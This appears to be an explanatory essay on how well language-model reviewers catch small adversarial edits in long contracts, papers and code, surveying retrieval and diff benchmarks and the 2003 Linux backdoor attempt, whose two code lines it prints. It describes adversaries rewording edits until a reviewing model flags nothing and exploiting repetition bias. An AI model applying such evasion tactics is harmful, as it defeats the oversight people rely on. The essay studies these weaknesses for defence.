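# Do language model reviewers notice small adversarial edits in long documents?

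## What it means for a reviewer to notice an edit

People now use language models to check contracts, financial reports, scientific papers and computer code for mistakes. A reviewer is a model that does this work, alone or with tools, by reading a text and reporting what is wrong with it. A good reviewer should catch adversarial edits, which are small changes that someone makes on purpose to alter a text's effect without anyone noticing. A reviewer notices an edit if it includes the change in its report, because detecting the change without reporting it wouldn't help the person who depends on the report.

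In an invented example, a manufacturer buys pumps from a supplier under a 60-page agreement, and clause 14 caps the supplier's liability for defective pumps at $5,000,000. Shortly before the parties sign, someone with access to the file deletes a zero, which lowers the cap to $500,000. If a bad batch of pumps later causes $4 million of damage, the manufacturer can recover only an eighth of it.

Suppose the editor changes clause 14 and nothing else. The insurance schedule on page 52 still obliges the supplier to carry cover "equal to the liability cap of $5,000,000". The two passages now contradict each other, so a reviewer can find the edit from the agreement alone, but it has to connect two distant pages that each read well separately. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on how models review long documents, calls this a cross-section defect. The contradiction shows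 that something is wrong, but someone needs the original, the text before the edit, to tell which figure the parties agreed on.

A more careful editor also changes the schedule and every other mention of the cap, so the agreement is consistent again. Comparing it with the original would still expose the change. Without the original, a reviewer has only outside knowledge, such as an email in which the parties agreed on $5 million, or a sense of what such contracts usually contain. If the manufacturer buys $40 million of pumps a year, a cap of $500,000 looks low. But some contracts do have low caps, so a reviewer that questions this one is raising a suspicion for a person to investigate.

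The editor could also delete clause 14 altogether. Now the supplier is the victim, since without a cap it may owe the full $4 million. An edit like this is an omission: it removes something and leaves nothing false on the page. Sometimes a trace remains, for instance a sentence elsewhere that begins "subject to the cap in clause 14". Once the editor has tidied such traces away, a reviewer without the original has to know that supply agreements usually limit liability, and ask where the limit went. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, draws the same line for court filings that lawyers draft with AI. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database. Nothing in the filing points to a controlling case that it leaves out, and the only way to find the gap is to do the research again. (In experiments on scientific papers, too, omissions are the hardest errors to catch.)

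In the last version, the editor deletes "not" from the sentence "The cap shall not apply to losses caused by late delivery". Both wordings are ordinary contract terms, no other clause addresses the point, and general knowledge of supply contracts does not favour either. A reviewer without the original or some record of the negotiations therefore has no way to detect the edit, and is not careless for missing it.

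### Three conditions that change the task

The four versions require different abilities, and so do the experiments on reviewers. A detection rate means little unless we know whether the reviewer had the original document, what the experimenters asked it to do, and whether the edit contradicted anything else in the text.

A reviewer who has both versions can compare them. An ordinary file-comparison program would list all four edits to the supply agreement, leaving the reviewer to judge which ones matter. Often, though, the reviewer has only one version. A company may receive only the other side's draft, and a newly written report has no earlier version.

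The request matters as much. In an open review, the reviewer has to find whatever is wrong without being told what to look for. In a directed check, it has to verify a named item or kind of error, such as whether clause 14 still caps liability at $5,000,000 or whether every cross-reference leads to the right clause. Real instructions fall at various points between the two. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave some models a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report and gave others 978 lines of operating instructions. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) used the request "Find any contradictions or inconsistencies", which is close to an open review but steers the model towards one family of errors.

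The *ContractScrub* benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) is more directed. It covers the final read-through of a contract for errors such as misused defined terms and wrong references. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of frontier models, uses this benchmark and gives a sample answer with three slots: the wrong clause number, the right one, and the place where the mistake occurs. A model that has to fill in these slots is looking for a known type of mistake. A directed check requires somebody to know what to ask, so a manufacturer who asks only about the size of the cap will learn nothing about late delivery.

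Careful reading can be enough to notice an edit only if the edit contradicts something else in the text. Lovering and colleagues limited their benchmark, FIND, to inconsistencies that a reader can detect within the document, and excluded those that require a database or a second document. Their test therefore resembles the case of the supply agreement, where the old figure remains on page 52. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered contracts, includes deliberate omissions and misaligned terminology as well as contradictions between sections. The manufacturer could not tell from a high score on contradictions alone whether a reviewer would notice the missing "not".

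### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose experimenters plant ten errors in a contract and a reviewer files eight reports. Six match planted errors. One identifies a real mistake by the contract's drafters that the experimenters hadn't known about. The last is about a clause with nothing wrong in it.

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of the planted or known errors that the reviewer reports, here six out of ten, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real problems, here seven out of eight, or about 88 percent. The complaint about the error-free clause is a false alarm. Counting only matches with planted errors would lower precision to six out of eight and penalise the reviewer for a correct report.

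Recall is the more important number for anyone worried about a hidden edit. *ContractScrub* ranks models by recall, and *Thomson* gives the reason: a lawyer can easily dismiss a needless flag, while a missed error may be expensive. This holds only while the flags are few. Recall is easy to inflate, since a reviewer that flags every sentence in the contract misses nothing, and a lawyer who received two hundred false alarms about a 60-page agreement would end up reading all 60 pages.

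Papers also report a "false-positive rate", but they use the term for two different measures. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that are clearly false. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* uses it for the rate at which a model asserts a defect in a document that has none. If a reviewer raises 100 flags on 15 clean papers, and five of the flags are false, each in a different paper, its false-positive rate is 5 percent by the first measure and 33 percent by the second.

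### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that 100 tokens make about 75 words, though the count varies with the model and the language.

The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, compares it to a working memory. The instructions, the documents, and the model's reasoning and answer all count towards the limit. Anthropic's current models have windows of one million tokens.

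Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page. At that rate, the supply agreement would be about 24,000 tokens, or 18,000 words, and a densely printed contract would be longer. A reviewer that also receives the original has about 48,000 tokens to read. Both versions fit easily in a million-token window, so a lack of room does not explain why a model misses the altered cap. However, Anthropic cautions that accuracy drops as the token count grows, and the edit may be only one or two of the 24,000 tokens.

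### How experimenters plant errors and score reviewers

Measuring recall requires knowing which errors a document contains, so researchers usually insert the errors themselves. They alter a real document in a chosen place and record the location and nature of the mistake in an answer key. Then they give the altered document to a reviewer and compare the reviewer's report with the key.

For FIND, financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 500 long documents, most of them financial reports and economic analyses. Creating, annotating and checking each one took two hours on average. In one example the body of a document puts a sum at $32,813,163 and the table below it shows $38,813,163, a difference of one digit. The reviewer has to quote the conflicting passages and explain the conflict. It may return a list of findings, because professional documents contain mistakes of their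 own, and a reviewer with only one answer to give might spend it on an error that nobody planted. Lovering and colleagues compare every item on the list with the key and keep the best match. If λ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the score over N documents is

(1/N) × Σ max λ,

where the maximum runs over the reviewer's findings for one document and the sum over all documents. With one planted error per document, this is recall.

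Zubeldia and colleagues used a language model to plant errors in recent papers. The model proposed edits to the source files, and an automatic check accepted or rejected each one. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy normally contained four errors: one each in the citations, numbers and mathematics, and one general error. The errors came in three grades. For example, a subtle numerical error is a second decimal that differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one is a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. The study uses the clean copies to count false alarms.

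A reviewer can describe the same mistake in many ways, so matching reports to the key takes judgement. Researchers mostly leave this to a second model, the judge. In FIND, the judge receives the document, the key and one of the reviewer's findings, and marks the finding correct or incorrect. It accepts incomplete evidence if the reviewer has clearly found the error, but rejects a vague complaint that something is off. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges from different companies and took the majority verdict, with a further pass over the full paper in doubtful cases.

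The judge has a much easier task than the reviewer because the key tells it exactly where to look, so using one language model to mark another is less circular than it may seem. Lovering and colleagues also compared their judge with human graders on 200 responses and found almost complete agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). The human check by Zubeldia and colleagues covered only one paper, so it provides weaker support.

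Precision is harder to measure automatically than recall. When a reviewer reports a problem that nobody planted, there is no answer key, so a person has to judge whether the problem is real. Lovering and colleagues gave such findings to financial experts, who at first agreed on only 58.8 percent of them and had to discuss the rest. Precision figures for technical documents are therefore less reliable than recall figures.

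Planted errors and adversarial edits are chosen for different purposes. An experimenter wants an objective mistake in a definite location, so that a judge can score whether the reviewer found it, and does not usually test the mistake on the reviewer beforehand. An adversary wants the reviewer to miss the edit. The careful editor of the supply agreement would avoid contradictions, and could then run the edited contract through the same commercial model that the manufacturer uses, rewording it until the model reports nothing. A reviewer that catches nine in ten planted errors may therefore catch far fewer edits from someone who can keep trying until one gets through. Zubeldia and colleagues list "adversarial gaming of known weaknesses" as a separate risk when such tools are widely used.

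The adversary is also constrained, because the edit must have a particular effect, which limits where it can go and how it can be worded. The adversary also may not know which model will read the text or what instructions that model will have. Recall on planted errors probably still overestimates recall against a capable adversary, but only a test with real adversarial pressure can show by how much.

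### Scalable oversight and the problem of length

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people use AI to help them supervise AI work they could not check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, refers to behaviour that people cannot "efficiently judge". People can have the skill to check a text and still be unable to judge it efficiently because it is long. Any manager at the pump manufacturer can see that $500,000 is less than $5,000,000, but it is hard to reach page 31 with the right figure in mind.

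Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One remedy in the AISI agenda is to give human judges an AI assistant, and a model that reviews long documents is one such assistant. People who rely on the reviewer act on its report, so an edit it misses goes through.

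Bowman and colleagues asked people questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but gave them only five minutes to make them rely on a model for information. At the normal pace, a person would need about 37 to 75 hours to read all the text that fits in a million-token context window once.

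## Finding a known item in a long text: needle-in-a-haystack tests

A model reviewer can report an altered clause only if it can find that clause in the document. The standard measure of this ability is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. *Nevermind* (2024), a paper on how models follow instructions, describes the usual version. The tester takes a long series of essays by the investor Paul Graham (the haystack) and inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle), which says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The tester then gives the model the whole text and asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

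The model passes if its answer mentions the sandwich and the park. The tester repeats the trial with the needle at different depths, from the first essay to the last, and with haystacks of different lengths. This shows whether the model misses information in particular parts of a long text.

A needle-in-a-haystack test is the easiest kind of directed check. The tester knows that the item exists and asks for it by name, in the needle's own words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, notes that a needle is also easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the text around it. When a liability cap in a supply agreement has been altered, the reviewer isn't told that the change exists or given its wording, and the cap is related to the text around it.

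### How attention finds a passage

Language models relate the parts of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information would help in processing this token, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers to others, and the value holds the information itself. To process a token, the model multiplies its query with the key of each earlier token, which gives a matching score s for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

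weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

and mixes the values in those proportions. When the model reaches the words "San Francisco" in the question, their queries match the keys of the needle, so information about the sandwich flows into the answer. A model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and again in each of its layers.

*UNREAL* (2026) uses attention to find the parts of a long text that are relevant to a question. It splits the text into chunks, averages the keys within each chunk and the queries within the question, and multiplies the two averages. It then averages the results over the attention heads to get each chunk's relevance score.

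The formula also suggests why longer inputs could make the needle harder to find. Suppose the needle is a single token with a score of 10, and every other token scores 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the needle receives 96 percent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18 percent among 100,000, and 2 percent among a million. Real models combine many heads and layers and do far better than this calculation implies, but the dilution still affects them. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave the same explanation in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. He said a model has to divide its attention over the entire input, so cutting irrelevant text helps.

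Text that resembles the needle interferes with finding it more than random filler does. In the invented example, a passage that scores 9 would get more than a third as much weight as the needle, however short the text. Consistent with this, *UNREAL* reports that passages a search step had selected as close to the question lowered accuracy more than the same number of random passages, even though the right passage was always present. Contracts contain many such near matches, since a 60-page agreement may have several caps, deadlines and notice periods in almost the same words.

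Position also matters because of how language models process text. In most models, a token can attend only to what comes before it, so the opening of a text affects the processing of everything after it. The usual ways of encoding position tend to favour nearby tokens, which helps text just before the question. Text in the middle has neither advantage, and Liu and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in their 2024 study "Lost in the Middle". When they moved the relevant passage through the input, accuracy was highest with the passage at the beginning or end and lowest with it in between.

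However, competition for attention cannot fully explain why models do worse on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested cases where models could retrieve all the evidence they needed. According to Kurfalı's talk *Conflict Blindness* (2026), accuracy on mathematics, coding and question answering still dropped by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew. It dropped even when the experimenters masked the irrelevant tokens or put the evidence right before the question. A model reviewer may therefore find the right clause in a long contract but reason about it less well than it would on a single page.

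### Harder versions of the test

By 2024 the original test no longer distinguished between models. *RULER* (2024) tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They had perfect results on the plain needle test, but almost all got worse on RULER's other tasks as the texts grew longer. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), a report on a family of models, lists the 13 tasks. Eight are needle searches, some with several needles. One requires the model to follow a chain of variables, each of which takes its value from the one before. Two require finding the most common words in the text, and two hide the answer to an ordinary question among unrelated paragraphs.

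Distracting text caused some of the failures in *RULER*. In others, the model ignored the document and answered from general knowledge. This second kind of failure is especially serious for a reviewer, because a model that reports the usual terms of a clause will miss an edit that changes them.

NoLiMa ("no literal matching"), a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, removes the words that the question and the needle share. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle places a character, Yuki, next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

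Small models do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered 36.7 percent of NoLiMa questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, the same model fell only from 86.4 to 77 percent over that range. Adjusting the model's position encoding for each question raised its NoLiMa score to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and 29.1 percent at 32,000. Position encoding is evidently part of the problem, but the score still fell with length. The Decoder notes that models built for step-by-step reasoning also had major drops on NoLiMa.

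People who check contracts often ask questions that share no key words with the clause that answers them. For example, a manager might ask "how much could we recover if a batch of pumps fails?" when the answer is in a clause on "aggregate liability".

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, hides the needle among near copies of it. The model receives a long conversation in which the user makes several almost identical requests. It must then reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the sixth of eight poems about rivers. All eight poems match the topic, so the model must also track their order. The hardest common version has eight needles.

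Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, designed the experiments in *Context Rot* (2025) to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, since longer tests often pose harder problems. The researchers kept the question and the needle fixed and changed only the amount of surrounding text. They tested 18 models with eight lengths and 11 needle positions. Performance fell with length across the experiments, and it fell faster when the needle had less in common with the question.

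In one test, models had to find the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The answer, contained in the needle, was to write every week. The researchers then added distractors, such as a tip from a college professor to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A confident wrong answer would be more dangerous to someone checking a contract, because it looks like a completed check.

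Position made no notable difference in these trials, so the U-shaped curve from "Lost in the Middle" does not appear in every test. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences at random than when they left the text coherent. Chroma had thought that a stray sentence might stand out more in a well-ordered essay, and it offers no firm explanation for the result. Contracts and reports are coherent, so the less favourable result applies to them.

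The evidence is mixed on whether a needle is harder to find when it fits its surroundings. In the Paul Graham essays, the models Chroma tested found needles about an unrelated subject more easily than needles about writing, but in a haystack of research papers the difference was minimal. Needle size has a clearer effect. *Hidden in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) found that models have more trouble with smaller needles, and a deleted zero or a missing "not" is about as small as a needle can be.

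### Scores in 2026

Scores on the eight-needle test have risen very quickly. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models that accepted a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at that length and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 percent on OpenAI's eight-needle test between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and a million. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

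Tasks that require a model to connect many passages leave more room for error. In GraphWalks, the text is a long list of links between points with meaningless names, and the model has to follow the links outwards from one point. Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.1 out of 100 on texts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on texts of a million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Part of the decline is due to the task getting harder, because a longer GraphWalks text contains a larger network to search, as Chroma points out.

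Cheaper models may also be less dependable. *Not All Needles Are Found*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four production models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that their reliability varied considerably with where the facts appeared in the text and how they were spread through it. A company that reviews thousands of contracts may well choose a cheaper model.

The best models can therefore search a 24,000-token supply agreement with little difficulty. If the manufacturer asks such a model for the cap in clause 14, it will very probably give the figure written there, whether or not the parties agreed to it.

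### When the text contains two answers

An edited document can contain both the old figure and the new one. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) tested how models respond when passages that answer a question contradict each other. They took Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words (7,000 tokens) and inserted three incompatible statements about an invented place, for example that the capital of Xaltruvia is Dralveth, that it is Fyrundell, and that it is Zequarith. Then they asked for the capital. No answer was correct, so a careful model should have pointed out the conflict or declined to choose.

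Across eight open models and two small commercial ones, 82.6 percent of answers named only one of the conflicting candidates, 14.2 percent named more than one, and 3.1 percent declined or expressed uncertainty. GPT-4.1-nano gave a single answer 97 percent of the time. In a trial with 50 haystacks, two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one answer. The researchers left them out of the full experiment for that reason and to save money, so the 82.6 percent figure describes weaker models.

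Repetition strongly influenced the choice. In the baseline layout, the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would favour a candidate were 63 times as high when it was stated five times instead of once. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, they were 2.3 times as high. An adversary could exploit this by changing a figure everywhere except in one obscure schedule, since the model would then tend to return the false figure and not mention the true one.

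Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the experiment with newer models and real news articles, in which two sentences gave different names for, say, the chairman of the same organisation. In the main trials, they instructed the model to answer with only the full name. They dropped that instruction in a smaller set of trials.

| Model | Length of text (words) | Told to give only the name | Answers with both names |
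|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | yes | 0 of 2,400 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25,000 | yes | 13 of 2,400 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | no | 1,113 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,000 | no | 367 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25,000 | no | 12 of 3,000 |

The zero in the top row is weaker evidence of a missed conflict than it looks, because a model that mentions a conflict after such an instruction is disobeying it. The third row is more informative because GPT-5.2 was free to mention both names, and it did so only 37 percent of the time in a text of about two pages. GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 12 percent to 0.4 percent as the text got longer.

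Kurfalı calls this behaviour conflict blindness. The model gives an answer that part of the text supports, without mentioning that another part contradicts it. This is harder to catch than hallucination, where nothing in the text supports the answer, because someone who checks the answer against its source passage will find that they agree.

These experiments used models at their lowest reasoning effort, and Östling and Kurfalı caution that the findings may not hold for the best models at full effort. They contrast their results with those of Lovering and colleagues, whose top models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions. Those models reasoned longer and were told to look for inconsistencies, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

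### From finding a passage to questioning it

All the needle tests supply the question, and the question does much of the work. Its words produce the queries that pick out the right passage among thousands. An open review gives the model far less to go on. "Find whatever is wrong with this agreement" does not resemble clause 14 any more than it resembles the other clauses, and a cap of $500,000 looks like any other contract term. A high needle score therefore shows that a model can reach any passage once something directs it there. It does not show that the model will remark on a wrong passage unasked. (If the editor has deleted the clause, there is no passage to reach, which is the problem that a test called AbsenceBench examines.)

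There is a good case for taking the scores more seriously, because a reviewer can't notice that page 52 contradicts clause 14 unless it can retrieve clause 14 when it reads page 52. Words in the text can also act as queries. When the model reads "liability cap of $5,000,000" in the insurance schedule, those words match the earlier clause on the liability cap. A model that reasons in steps can also write its own queries. It might list every figure in the agreement and look up each other place where the same figure should appear, which turns one open review into a few hundred directed checks. With GPT-5.4's score on similar passages, many of these lookups in a very long file might have returned the wrong clause, whereas GPT-6 Astra would make far fewer of these mistakes. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes the same case for question answering over long texts, and its tests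 require models to cite the needles that support their answers.

Models sometimes comment on an anomaly without being asked to look for one. When Chroma asked Claude Opus 4 to copy a long run of the word "apple" containing one "apples", the model sometimes pointed out the discrepancy before or instead of copying the text. But the request for an exact copy made every letter relevant, and one plural in a row of identical words is much easier to notice than a wrong number in a contract.

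A paired experiment could show how far retrieval limits reviewers. Researchers would give a model the altered agreement for an open review and, in separate sessions, ask it for the cap in clause 14 and the cap in the insurance schedule. If the model missed contradictions mainly in documents where it also got a direct question wrong, better retrieval should raise recall. If it answered both questions correctly but still reported nothing, the problem would be how it uses passages it can already find. If needle scores and recall both rose across model generations, that would be weaker evidence that retrieval limits reviewers, because newer models also reason better.

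Kurfalı lists three possible explanations for conflict blindness: the model never represents the conflict internally, it represents the conflict in early layers and then loses it, or it represents the conflict but something like repetition overrides it. He proposes examining models' internal activity to distinguish these explanations. In the last two cases, the information is present at some stage, so different instructions or training might get the model to report it. Results on the two-page texts already suggest that retrieval isn't the only obstacle. GPT-5.2 found at least one of the names every time, but in 63 percent of the trials where it could have mentioned both, it gave only one.

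## Comparing an edited text with its original

In November 2003, someone apparently broke into a server and added two lines to a copy of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. A second system, CVS, held a duplicate for people who did not want to use BitKeeper, and the intruder changed only the duplicate. These are the two lines:

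```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that an expert reading casually would take the code inserted in that attempt for harmless error checking. The code seems to return an error when user number zero runs a program that calls a certain function with an odd combination of options. In the C programming language, however, "==" compares two values, while "=" changes the first value to the second. The code has a single equals sign before the zero, so it sets the user's number to zero instead of checking whether it is zero. User number zero is "root", who can do anything on the machine, so any program that made this odd call would have gained complete control.

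An automatic check exposed the lines; nobody found them by reading the code. *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), a thread on the kernel developers' mailing list, describes the check. Every night, computers at Larry McVoy's company, which made BitKeeper, exported the code to CVS, copied the updated files to the public server, and compared the checksums of the two copies. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if the contents do. One file did not match, and McVoy repaired it the same day.

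A program that could not interpret the code had found the change. When a reader asked what it was, McVoy posted the two changed lines. Twenty-five minutes later another developer, Chad Kitching, suggested that they were an attempted backdoor. McVoy, an expert with only those two lines to read, agreed and admitted that he had missed it.

### What a file comparison does

A checksum shows that two files differ, but not where. To list the differences, people use a file-comparison program, often called a diff program after a standard Unix tool. The classic method looks for the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order. Let L(i, j) be the length of that series for the first i lines of the original and the first j lines of the edited version. If line i of the original is identical to line j of the edited version, then

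L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1,

and if the lines differ,

L(i, j) = max( L(i − 1, j), L(i, j − 1) ).

The program starts from empty texts, where L is 0, fills in a table of these values, and traces back through it to recover the matching lines. Unmatched lines in the original are deletions, and unmatched lines in the edited version are additions. Suppose the original is 117, 121, 125, 129, 133 and the edited version is 117, 125, 129, 133. The longest shared series is the four numbers in the edited version, so 121 is a deletion.

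This method finds every change in the compared text. The program matches a line only with an exact copy of itself and lists every line that has no match, so an empty list means the two texts are the same. It finds deleted clauses as easily as added ones and is as reliable on page 500 as on page 1. In the supply agreement, the program would list the clause with the $5,000,000 cap as deleted and the clause with the $500,000 cap as added. A word-by-word comparison would list only the two figures.

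The list doesn't show which changes are important. A corrected comma takes up as much space as a missing "not", and a moved paragraph appears as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, contrasts this kind of string matching with methods that align passages by meaning, which come closer to what a person would call an edit. With either method, someone still has to decide which changes matter. A model reviewer could help with that decision, and experiments on contracts test how well models judge a counterparty's changes.

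### AbsenceBench

A model given both versions but no list of differences has to find the changes by reading. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this when the only changes are deletions. They removed about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave the model both versions, and asked it to list exactly the missing lines. For poems, they told the model that a student was reciting from memory and wanted to know which lines were missing.

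The benchmark has 4,302 cases drawn from poems, number sequences and pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The poems run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences contain numbers separated by a fixed step, in ascending, descending or random order. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, set out as a list of added and removed lines. The originals average 2,700 tokens, and the whole input, with both versions and the instructions, averages about 5,000, a small fraction of what these models can take in.

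A model could achieve perfect recall here by copying out the whole original, so Fu and colleagues used the F1 score, which also depends on precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a tenth of the lines were missing, a model that copied the whole original would have 100 percent recall, 10 percent precision, and an F1 score of about 18 out of 100. The table shows the F1 scores of six of the 14 models, and "reasoning" marks those that worked through the problem in writing before they answered.

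| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

No model scored above 40 on pull requests. Mixtral-8x7B has a perfect score on needle-in-a-haystack tests of the same length, yet on poems it did worse than a model that copied out the whole original. Fu and colleagues ran Gemini and Claude with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9 percent on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens per case. Gemini wrote 5.7 tokens of reasoning for every token of the original, possibly because it was reconstructing the document to find where the two versions differed.

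Scores on poems also fell as the text grew, even below 5,000 tokens, whereas Fu and colleagues say needle tests become harder at about 100,000. The relationship between length and score was weaker for number sequences and almost absent for pull requests.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern because an adversary may need to delete only one. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long gap is easier because the model can keep reciting the original until it reaches a line that survived. Part of the effect comes from the scoring, though, because guessing scores lower when deletions are rarer. Copying out the whole text gets an F1 score of 67 when half the lines are missing, but 18 when a tenth are.

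To compare deletions with additions, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and pull requests at the same rate at which they had earlier removed lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored close to 99.5 at finding the additions in the poems and at least 86.2 in the pull requests. Their scores for finding deletions in the same kinds of text ranged from 29 to 73.5. Fu and colleagues put the average drop at 56.9 percent.

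This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a list of code changes, so a model can spot it without looking at the original. A fairer test would insert lines in the style of the surrounding text, such as a plausible extra line of verse, so that the model could find them only by comparing the two versions.

### Whether attention explains the misses

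Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, the mechanism that matches a query with the keys of the tokens in a text. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited version, and so no keys for a query to match. If this explanation is right, putting text in the gap should help, so they repeated the test with a placeholder containing the words "missing line" at each deletion.

All three models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Claude's score on pull requests rose from 35.7 to 64.9. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less than the words did.

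The explanation predicts this result, but so do others. A placeholder gives attention something to match, but it also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person checking a recitation too. To separate the two effects, one could leave the text unmarked and state the positions in the instructions, for example "one line is missing after line 40". If this helped as much as the placeholder, the benefit would come from the information and would be little evidence about attention.

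A model can also, in principle, use attention to detect a deletion. Suppose line 41 of a poem is missing from the edited version, so line 42 comes directly after line 40. When the model processes line 42 of the edited version, its queries can match line 42 of the original, and from there it can look at the line before. It then has to detect that this line differs from line 40. Models fail at this more often than at finding a sentence planted in a long text, possibly because it takes more steps.

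Results from a later model support this weaker version of the explanation. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on describing benchmarks in a machine-readable format, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench on Claude 4 Sonnet, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A coding agent built the test twice, once from the original paper and once from a description in the new format. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems in both versions and 100 on number sequences, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 73.5 and 91.4 without reasoning. The new model also relies on attention, so attention alone can't account for the earlier scores.

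Some of the improvement came from how the researchers ran the test. In their first attempt, the scores over all three kinds of text were 71.3 and 58.6. After they processed the cases in batches of 80, checked that each batch was complete and repeated the faulty ones, the scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6.

Pull requests remained difficult, with F1 scores of 44.7 and 23.4. The model found nearly all the missing lines, with recall of 99.9 percent in one version and 92.6 percent in the other, but it also listed many lines that were not missing. A typical case had about four missing lines, and the model listed 13 in the better version and 26 in the worse one. The better version used the original paper's instructions, which direct the model to the changed lines of the pull request. A low F1 score can therefore come from false alarms as well as missed deletions, and these need different remedies. A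 person could quickly check 13 candidates against the edited file, but that check would not reveal a deletion the model never listed.

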